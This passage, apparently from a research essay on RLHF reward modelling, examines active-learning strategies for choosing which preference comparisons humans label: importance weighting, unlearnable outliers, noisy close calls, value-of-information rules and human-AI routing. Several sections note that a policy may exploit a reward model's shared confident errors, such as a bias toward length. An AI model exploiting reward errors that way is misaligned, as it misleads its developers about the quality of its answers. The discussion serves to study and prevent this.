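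The correction works only if every comparison in the pool has some chance of being selected. A rule that always takes the highest-scoring comparison gives all the others a probability of zero, and no weight can make up for comparisons that are never selected. Farquhar and colleagues suggest turning the scores into selection probabilities, or picking at random some of the time.

In their tests, the weights led to better linear regression models, and a few labels were enough to get close to the best possible fit. For a neural network with about 80,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits, the weights removed the bias from targeting but made the trained network slightly worse. This is because overfitting makes the loss on the training data too low, and targeting partly offsets that by picking hard cases, which raise the loss. Removing only the targeting bias leaves the overfitting bias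 with nothing to offset it.

Reward models built on language models can overfit too, so this is some reason to leave the weights out. In reward misgeneralization, the training data usually don't represent the test data. Farquhar and colleagues also expect the correction to matter less in that situation, because the shift between the two is then the bigger problem.

Importance weights may have little effect on a large network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influence a deep network early in training, but the effect fades if the network can fit all its training labels. The usual loss for preference labels shrinks exponentially as the score difference grows, from 0.0067 at a difference of 5 to 0.000045 at 10. With a loss like that, a linear classifier that can fit every label ends up with the same boundary whatever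 the weights. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that weights keep their influence if the loss shrinks more slowly. Weights may also matter for a reward model that trains for only one pass over noisy labels, because it may never fit them all.

Sagawa and colleagues similarly found that, for misleading features, discarding ordinary examples worked and reweighting did not. Which comparisons go into the training set probably matters more than their weights.

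### Questions that no model could learn

A case can be unusual because the model can't learn it. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested active learning on questions about images, using five models and four datasets. They chose which cases to label with rules based on confidence, entropy, disagreement and diversity. None consistently beat random selection, and some did worse.

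To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole pool and recorded its confidence in each correct answer during training. For 25% to 30% of the examples, its confidence stayed low throughout. Wrong labels were too rare to explain this. All 100 examples in a sample of these belonged to recognizable groups, which they call *collective outliers*, such as questions that require reading text in the image, using outside knowledge, or guessing which of several objects the question means. The selection rules picked many of these outliers early and turned to easier examples only as the outliers ran out.

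Removing half the pool, mostly outliers, made active learning two to three times as efficient as random selection. Removing a quarter or a tenth helped less. These results are good evidence about the cause, but removing outliers this way isn't a practical remedy, because finding them required labels for the whole pool.

Current models can read text in images, so those questions are no longer a problem. But some comparisons can still be beyond a reward model's abilities, such as two long proofs that differ in one subtle step. Its uncertainty about them may stay high no matter how many labels it gets, so a targeting rule would keep selecting them.

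### Hard preference pairs

Something similar happens with preference data. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models with DPO on half of a dataset, measured their loss on the other half, and counted the pairs with the highest loss as difficult. Adding the difficult pairs to the training data lowered the win rate by 9.4%. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help, so mislabeling was probably not the main cause. Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data, and one with 14 billion did best on the easiest 81%.

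Gao and colleagues recommend removing the hardest pairs, which is risky if the aim is to prevent misgeneralization. A model that has learned to prefer longer responses has a high loss on the rare cases in the length example, so the filter would discard the comparisons that could correct it. Their main measure, win rates on general chat prompts, might not show this problem.

A pair can also be difficult because its two answers are close in quality. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided a dataset into three groups by the gap between the two answers' ratings and trained a model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The model performed worse when trained on pairs with smaller gaps, which fits *ActiveUltraFeedback*'s finding that close pairs of strong answers are of little use for training. Close pairs were common in both datasets that Pang and colleagues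 examined, where about half the pairs had a gap below 1.

They got better results by using DPO only for the clearer pairs and then training the model to imitate the preferred answer in the close ones. This makes sense when both answers are good, because either is worth imitating. An ordinary reward model can't use close pairs this way, since it scores answers and doesn't write them.

A large gap doesn't guarantee a correct label, either. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) gives an example in which a reward model scored a wrong answer above the correct one, while the language model's implicit reward was much higher for the correct one.

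### Close calls and wrong labels

People agree less about pairs that are close in quality. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark for rebuilding scientific figures as editable slides, an automated judge and human annotators agreed about half the time when the judge's scores were less than two points apart, and 87% of the time when they were more than ten apart. Human annotators agreed with each other on only 59.1% of the pairs that more than one annotator judged. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) also found that experts agreed less when the systems they compared were close in quality.

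The information a label provides falls faster than its accuracy. If two answers are equally likely to be better before labeling, a label that is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits of information about which is better. A label that is right 60% of the time provides 0.029 bits, so it takes about 18 of them to provide as much.

Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, measured how targeting affects label quality. They paid nine or ten crowd workers to classify 3,000 texts in each of three datasets, then simulated active learning with the workers' answers. The table shows the share of selected texts that ended up with a correct label, calculated from the paper's averages. In the relabeling method, several workers label the same text.

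| Dataset | Random | Most uncertain | Relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 71% | 66% | 77% |
| Consumer complaints | 72% | 67% | 72% |
| Film genres | 57% | 50% | 74% |

The most uncertain texts got fewer correct labels on all three datasets, by five to seven percentage points. These are topic labels, not preferences, and each result averages only three runs. Still, texts that a classifier is uncertain about are often hard for crowd workers to label, and answer pairs that a reward model is uncertain about are probably often hard for people to compare.

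### Simulated labelers and real ones

Most experiments on targeting use simulated labels, so their results may not carry over to people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* tested targeting with both simulated and human labels. Its new method, Preference EKF, updates the reward model and its uncertainty after every label using a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a quantity from noisy measurements. Zhou and Bıyık compared it with four other methods on 12 simulated robot tasks. The table shows how much selection by information gain improved the fit to unseen simulated labels, averaged over the labeling process.

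| Method | Gain over random selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five models | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling of the last layer's weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Preference EKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Targeting clearly helped three of the five methods. The ensemble gained the most, but switching from the ensemble to Preference EKF helped more than targeting did. Preference EKF with random labels did better than the ensemble with targeted labels by about 0.04.

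With labels from crowd workers, targeting helped none of the methods. Noise on close pairs alone does not explain this, because targeting helped with simulated labels that also had such noise. Around 5% to 15% of the simulated labels were wrong, and the Bradley-Terry formula that generated them makes mistakes most often when two clips are close.

Zhou and Bıyık suspect that the crowd workers differed in their preferences. That would also explain why every method, including random selection, fitted the crowd labels poorly. The test with crowd labels used five runs per task instead of 12, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

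*Diverging Preferences* (2024) supports the idea that disagreement often isn't random error. It found that annotators disagree about answer length, formatting, matters of taste, and when a model should refuse a request. If 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, a reward model that gives each answer a single score can't represent both groups.

### Limiting the damage

The simplest remedy is to pick some of the labeled cases at random. In the length example, if 20% of the labeled cases are picked at random and the rest are still split equally between rare and ordinary cases, the rare cases make up 41% of the labels instead of 50%. That reduction is enough for the accuracy reward to have the lowest error without weights. If the developer does use weights, the random share keeps them below about 5. But the proofs by Farquhar and colleagues cover only the estimate of average loss,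 so they don't show that a model trained on such a mixture generalizes better.

Diversity rules spread the labels over different kinds of comparison. One of them, *D-optimal design*, chooses comparisons that together determine as many of the model's parameters as precisely as possible. In *Reviving The Classics* (2025), it beat the other rules at batch sizes from 125 to 1,000, and smaller batches with more frequent retraining worked better. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, D-optimal design did well early and then stalled. The paper's own rule, which combines D-optimal design with uncertainty, did best. Melo and colleagues also needed both diversity and uncertainty on the Reddit summaries. But diversity doesn't protect against unlearnable cases. Karamcheti and colleagues found that their diversity rules kept picking outliers because outliers are unlike everything else.

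Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty should keep a selection rule from choosing comparisons that are merely noisy. The best evidence for this comes from Zhou and Bıyık's simulated labels. Information gain, which subtracts the expected label noise, worked better than vote disagreement, and plain entropy worked worst. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) found that the two kinds of uncertainty complemented each other, but its models classified solution steps as correct or incorrect, a task with less room for differences in taste.

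*JUCAL* (2026) recommends measuring more about each case, instead of labeling more cases, when most of the uncertainty is aleatoric. For preference labels, that could mean showing labelers a longer clip or the sources behind an answer.

Repeated labels help when people make occasional, independent mistakes. In Totakura and colleagues' film-genre experiments, the labeling budget covered only about four texts per round with relabeling, compared with 20 with random selection, but relabeling still produced a significantly better classifier. Repetition is inefficient for close calls. If each label is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right only 68% of the time, and it takes around 40 labels to reach 90%. Repetition also doesn't fix mistakes that people share. All ten workers gave the wrong topic for 89 of the 3,000 news texts, including a report on currency traders that nine labeled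 "Business" but whose label in the dataset was "World".

For close calls, it may be better to let people say they can't decide. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends an "unsure" option and tracking how often people use it, since frequent use can be a sign of ambiguous comparisons or unclear instructions. A developer could then stop paying for more labels of that kind.

A randomly drawn test set avoids this distortion in the final measurement. But 1,000 random comparisons from the pool in the length example contain only about 50 rare cases. If the model gets half of those wrong, its estimated error rate on rare cases has a standard error of seven percentage points. With 500 rare and 500 ordinary cases, the standard error falls to about two points, and the error on the whole pool can still be estimated by weighting rare cases by 0.1 and ordinary ones by 1.9. Farquhar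 and colleagues recommend such weights for testing even where they hurt training, because a finished model can't overfit to its test data. The same test labels can be reweighted for other mixtures, with weights of 0.6 and 1.4 for a policy that produces 30% rare cases.

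## Is targeting the best use of scarce human judgment?

Uncertainty targeting is a good use of part of a label budget, but not all of it. It finds more errors per label than random checking, but it never selects cases where the models agree, and a policy can learn to exploit the errors there.

### The case for targeting

Human labels are scarce, and many comparisons teach a reward model almost nothing. Liu, Shi and Sun give a formula for this in their survey. Suppose the model predicts that people will prefer the first answer with probability p, and the two answers differ by d in some feature. The information that one label provides about the weight on that feature is then

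p(1 − p) × d²

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99, so for the same d, about 25 labels at p = 0.99 provide as much information as one label at p = 0.5. If the model's predictions are nearly certain for most of the pool, random labeling uses most of the labels on comparisons whose answers the model could have predicted.

Theoretical results also support targeting. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) always labels the prompt and answer pair with the greatest uncertainty. This quickly reduces uncertainty about the reward for every prompt, which limits how far the final policy can fall short of the best one. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) requests a label only when the predicted preference is uncertain enough, and proves a near-optimal tradeoff between the number of labels and the reward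 lost while learning.

The signal does not have to be accurate either. Gleave and Irving found only a weak correlation between disagreement and error, at most 0.36, but random selection uses none of this information.

The formula is weak because p is the model's own prediction. If the model is 99% sure but wrong, the formula gives only 0.0099, even though the label might be the most useful one in the pool. *Active Preference Optimization* avoids this problem by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so its uncertainty estimates can cover the true reward. An ensemble of neural networks doesn't guarantee this coverage.

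### What a label is worth

Decision theorists rate a question by its *value of information*, which *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes as the benefit of learning an uncertain outcome before making a choice. Here the choice is which policy to use. Let V(π) be the true reward a developer expects from policy π, and V(π | y) the expected reward once a label has come back as y. The value of requesting the label is

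E_y[max_π V(π | y)] − max_π V(π)

The first term averages over the possible labels, assuming the developer picks the best policy after seeing each one. If the developer would pick the same policy whatever the label, the value is zero. Otherwise, it is the chance that the label changes the policy times the average improvement when it does.

Disagreement can be a poor stand-in for this, as two made-up comparisons show:

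| Comparison | Ensemble | Chance that the label changes the policy | Improvement if it does | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two jokes | Evenly split | 50% | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Short accurate answer against long wrong answer | Agrees on the long one | 2% | 10 | 0.20 |

Disagreement ranks the jokes first, but a label on the other pair is worth four times as much.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues wanted to choose queries by their value of information but left this to future work. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, explain that calculating this value usually takes too much computation. They also found a shortcut for questions that ask people to pick their favorite from a set. Under fairly general assumptions, the best set to ask about is also the best set to recommend, meaning the one from which the person's choice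 is likely to be most valuable. This approach favors options that might be excellent over those that are merely uncertain, much like double Thompson sampling.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) tested a rule that comes closer to the value of information. In one example, a robot collects food for someone and has time for only a few steps. Two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the person's opinion of those two foods can't affect the choice. The robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

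The method trains a policy for each of several plausible rewards. It then finds the two policies whose difference in reward is most uncertain and selects the question that reveals most about that difference. In one test, simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and each method got 20 simulated ratings of short clips. The table shows how much less true reward each method's final policy earned than a policy trained on the true reward.

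| Selection rule | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Greatest uncertainty about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Difference between plausible best policies | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Targeting uncertainty about the reward was no better than random selection, but targeting only the uncertainty that mattered for the choice of policy removed most of the loss. The learned reward wasn't necessarily more accurate overall. The advantage was less consistent on standard robot tasks with 1,400 comparisons, where Lindner and colleagues' method learned faster on average but did worse than random selection on a few.

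Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that many different rewards lead to the same behavior, so labels that distinguish between them are wasted. Their rule for choosing comparisons to label ignores such differences. It beat ordinary information gain in three settings, including a robotics task in which the environment changed.

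Targeting disagreement works better when the disagreement is between the options the developer is choosing among. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) uses labels to find the best of several language models. Its approximation of information gain favors questions to which the plausible best models give different answers, because a label can hardly separate models that answer similarly.

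These rules don't solve misgeneralization, though. Lindner and colleagues warn that their method aims for a good policy in a single environment and may not be the best way to learn a reward that generalizes. The person's opinion of the pear is useless until the robot works in a building where it can reach it. The rules also depend on the model's own estimates. In the example with the long wrong answer, the 2% has to come from outside the ensemble, such as from past audits, because an ensemble whose members agree on the long answer would put the chance near zero.

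### A budget of 1,000 labels

Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons and can label 1,000 of them. The ensemble's members disagree on 10% of the comparisons, and the ensemble is wrong on 30% of those. They agree on the other 90%, and the ensemble is wrong on 2% of those.

| Where the labels go | Comparisons | Errors among them | Errors found with 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed cases | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
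| Agreed cases | 9,000 | 180 | 20 |
| Random cases | 10,000 | 480 | 48 |

Labelers find an error with 30% of targeted labels and 4.8% of random ones, so targeting finds about six times as many errors per label. But even if the labelers make no mistakes and the model learns every correction, 180 of the 480 errors (37.5%) remain, and the ensemble's disagreement does not reveal them.

Those 180 errors make up 1.8% of the pool, but training a policy against the corrected model may make them much more common. If the policy learns to produce one kind of these errors in a fifth of its answers, the error rate will be at least 20%, compared with 4.8% before any labels were collected.

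Some errors also do more harm than others. A label on a disputed case is 15 times as likely to find an error as a label on an agreed case, so targeting is the better use of labels unless errors on agreed cases are more than 15 times as harmful. That could easily be true if the disputes are about jokes and the errors on agreed cases are false medical claims.

Moving 100 of the 1,000 labels to randomly chosen agreed cases seems worthwhile. It would leave about 30 disputed errors uncorrected, but it would give the developer an 87% chance of finding at least one of the 180 errors that the models agree on. If most of those 180 have the same cause, such as a preference for length, finding one could lead the developer to the rest.

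### Sending the hard cases to people

In practice, the choice is often whether a person or an AI system should label each case. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, so their labels were not preference labels. The AI rater searched the web, judged each sentence 50 times and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of runs that gave this verdict.

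The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote of about five people. Jain and colleagues then gave people only the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The human majority was right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%, so using the human verdicts for these sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when people were shown the AI's search results and selected quotes, but not its verdict.

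This is strong evidence for targeting over random assignment. Judging by people's average accuracy, overall accuracy would have fallen to about 86.7% if they had rated 280 random sentences instead, because people were usually worse than the AI. Targeting also cut the human work by 85%.

But targeting missed about 53% of the AI's errors. Of about 236 errors, about 111 were among the 280 sentences that people rated, and the other 125 were in sentences that people never saw. Even perfect human raters would have raised accuracy only to 93.5%. The budget example, where 37.5% of the errors remained, was more favorable to targeting than this real case.

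*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar division of labor on preference labels. GPT-4o labeled every pair, and a reward model trained on those labels. *RLTHF* then reversed GPT-4o's labels on the pairs where the reward model disagreed most strongly, without having people label them. People labeled pairs on which the reward model disagreed less strongly or barely agreed. *RLTHF* repeated this process for several rounds.

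| Dataset | Share of pairs that people labeled | GPT-4o's accuracy | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (assistant answers) | 6% | 74.7% | 89.6% |
| TL;DR (Reddit summaries) | 7% | 78.8% | 88.0% |

Policies improved too. Xu and colleagues used the final reward model to relabel the whole dataset, then trained a policy on the new labels with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each policy's answers with those of the starting model.

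| Source of labels | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On HH-RLHF, Xu and colleagues calculate that each targeted human label raised the reward model's accuracy 15.9 times as much as a randomly chosen one. Much of that advantage probably comes from repeating each human label four times in the training data and leaving out the GPT-4o labels that looked least reliable. Without these two steps, five rounds of targeted labels raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8%, whereas with them it reached 87.7%. The random baseline mixed human labels in with GPT-4o's, so the same dilution that Chew and Wang found may have lowered its accuracy.

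The labels that counted as correct may also be wrong. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the original human labels, then reversed every label that conflicted with the model's ranking. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. The reversed labels produced better policies, so many of the originals were probably mistakes. But if the reward model had learned to reward length, they would also have reversed correct labels that favored a short, accurate answer. The experiment therefore can't show whether targeting corrects errors of this kind.

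### Targeting known errors

Developers can also use human labels to find where a reward model is wrong, then look for similar cases. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, did this while assembling 26 million preference pairs. People first checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol. For each checked pair, the method retrieved similar ones from an unverified pool:

- eight if the reward model got the checked pair wrong
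- 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if it gave the correct answer a probability p above 0.5

The method retrieved four more pairs for each pair the model got right with 60% confidence, and one more for each it got right with 95% confidence. It retrieved eight for every wrong prediction, even if the model had been certain. This can reveal errors that every model in an ensemble would share, provided the checked set contains an example. Language models then labeled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples.

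On the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model's scores reflect substance rather than style, the main resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.5%, compared with 49.3% for the team's earlier model of the same size. Liu, Zeng and colleagues didn't test how much of the gain came from the retrieval rule and how much from having more and cleaner data.

They did test the effect of human work in a smaller experiment. Filtering the new data with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. The conditions under which people worked also mattered:

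| What the labelers had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and the full checking protocol | 3.2 |

The 0.4-point gain from unaided labels may not be real, since results differed by up to 0.6 points between the sets of pairs compared. Letting labelers check claims and run code may help more than a better selection rule, but it takes longer, and the comparison doesn't measure the gain per hour.

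The final stage of the project used no human labels. One of its filters kept a pair's existing label whenever the reward model agreed with it. If the label and the model both favored a long wrong answer, the filter kept the error.

Other projects keep people involved in every case. In *CropReward* (2026), people labeled 106,995 comparisons between two crops of the same photograph for a dataset called CropBench. Five AI judges vote on each pair, and their agreement determines how many people assess it. People never see the votes, and they provide every final label, even when the judges agree.

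### Other uses of the same hours

Labeling the current policy's outputs is the most direct way to find errors that optimization has made more common. Wolf and colleagues' policies improved over several rounds of such labels, without any selection by uncertainty. Adversarial search can find far more errors per label. People confirmed 79% to 100% of the apparent errors that Bukharin and colleagues' attackers found, compared with 30% in the budget example. But an ordinary policy might never produce the answers that these attackers find.

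Training labelers can help as much as finding better questions for them. If labelers improve from 60% to 69% accuracy, each label provides almost four times as much information. In Jain and colleagues' study, individual accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% as people gained practice. But raters in the later experiments, some of whom had AI assistance, completed about 13 ratings an hour instead of 25, so some of the improvement may have come from taking more time.

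Help that works for beginners can reduce experienced raters' accuracy. Once people had practiced, the search results and quotes no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer who routes hard cases to people needs to keep testing what to show them.

People could also spend the time writing principles. A rule such as "do not prefer an answer because it is longer" covers every comparison, and both labelers and AI judges can apply it. But principles may not be enough without examples. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o had written criteria and still mislabeled about a quarter of the pairs in HH-RLHF, though it is an old model and current ones may follow written criteria better. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding similar human-checked examples to the instructions for AI labelers raised the average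 score by 0.9 points.

AI judges are the cheapest option. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts the cost of an AI judgment at a cent or less. A five-minute judgment from a person earning $30 an hour costs $2.50, enough for at least 250 AI judgments. But the AI's scores vary between runs and often don't match people's. Human judgments are still needed to train and evaluate AI raters, and Jain and colleagues describe this as current practice.

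### Two objections to targeting

One objection to targeting is that it takes too much computing. *Random Is Hard to Beat* reports a 20.2-fold overhead. Lindner and colleagues' corridor experiments took about 40 hours, compared with two to three for the simpler rules, or almost two extra hours for each of the 20 ratings. The extra computing may still be worthwhile when experts supply the labels, but probably not when an AI does, because a developer can then afford to label the whole pool.

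The more serious objection is that targeting can give false assurance. In the budget example, 1,000 perfect labels could reduce disagreement to almost zero but still leave 180 errors. A developer who watches only disagreement would conclude that the reward model is finished. In Young's experiment, disagreement almost vanished although the true uncertainty hadn't changed.

In practice, a developer could mistake a model that makes confident errors for one that has learned human preferences. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has effectively captured human preferences when the pairs selected for labeling no longer have distinctive features. But the developer would see the same thing if the model were confident in all its remaining errors.

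Defenders of targeting can reply that this is a problem with the stopping rule and that a developer can fix it by measuring errors separately. *Metric Match* (2026) describes methods that correct the bias in automated scores with a small set of human labels, usually collected on a random subset. In the budget example, 300 random labels after the targeted round would find about five of the remaining errors on average, with a 0.4% chance of finding none. The reply works if the developer sets those labels aside in advance, though the usual limits of random audits still apply.

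A slightly larger budget can also make up for some missed errors. In *ACT as Human* (2025), an AI critic sends labels it suspects are wrong to people for checking. With a perfect critic, people would need to check only as many labels as there were errors. The critic missed some, so the models trained on the corrected data were slightly worse. Adding 10% to the human budget nearly closed the gap on four of six datasets and reduced it on the other two. The extra budget works best when the missed errors rank just below the labels people already check, which isn't true of errors that every model makes with confidence.

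### When each use wins

The best use of the next hour depends on what is currently limiting the reward model:

| Use of the next hour | When it is likely to be best |
|---|---|
| Disputed cases | People are clearly more accurate than the models on these cases, and the answers could change the policy |
| Random cases from the pool | The ensemble has too few labels for its disagreement to mean much, or the developer needs an estimate of the error rate |
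| The current policy's outputs | The policy now produces answers unlike those in the training data |
| Adversarial search | The policy will train hard against the reward model, and people can recognize the errors |
| Training and tools for labelers | Labelers do little better than chance on the important cases, or can't check the facts |
| Written principles | The same dispute keeps coming up, and people can state how to resolve it |
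| Routing easy cases to AI judges | The AI is more accurate than people on those cases, and random human checks confirm it |

These conditions change during a project. In the budget example, disputed cases are the best choice for most of the first 1,000 labels. Once people have labeled them all, labeling another 1,000 cases from the remaining pool would turn up only about 20 errors, so searching the policy's outputs is probably a better use of their time.

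The exact split may not matter much for average performance. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) studied the related choice of how to divide an annotation budget between fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning. A wide range of splits came within 2% to 10% of the best result, and the range grew with model size. But a 2% tolerance can hide the errors that matter most here. In the budget example, the errors that all the models share affect only 1.8% of comparisons before the policy starts to exploit them.
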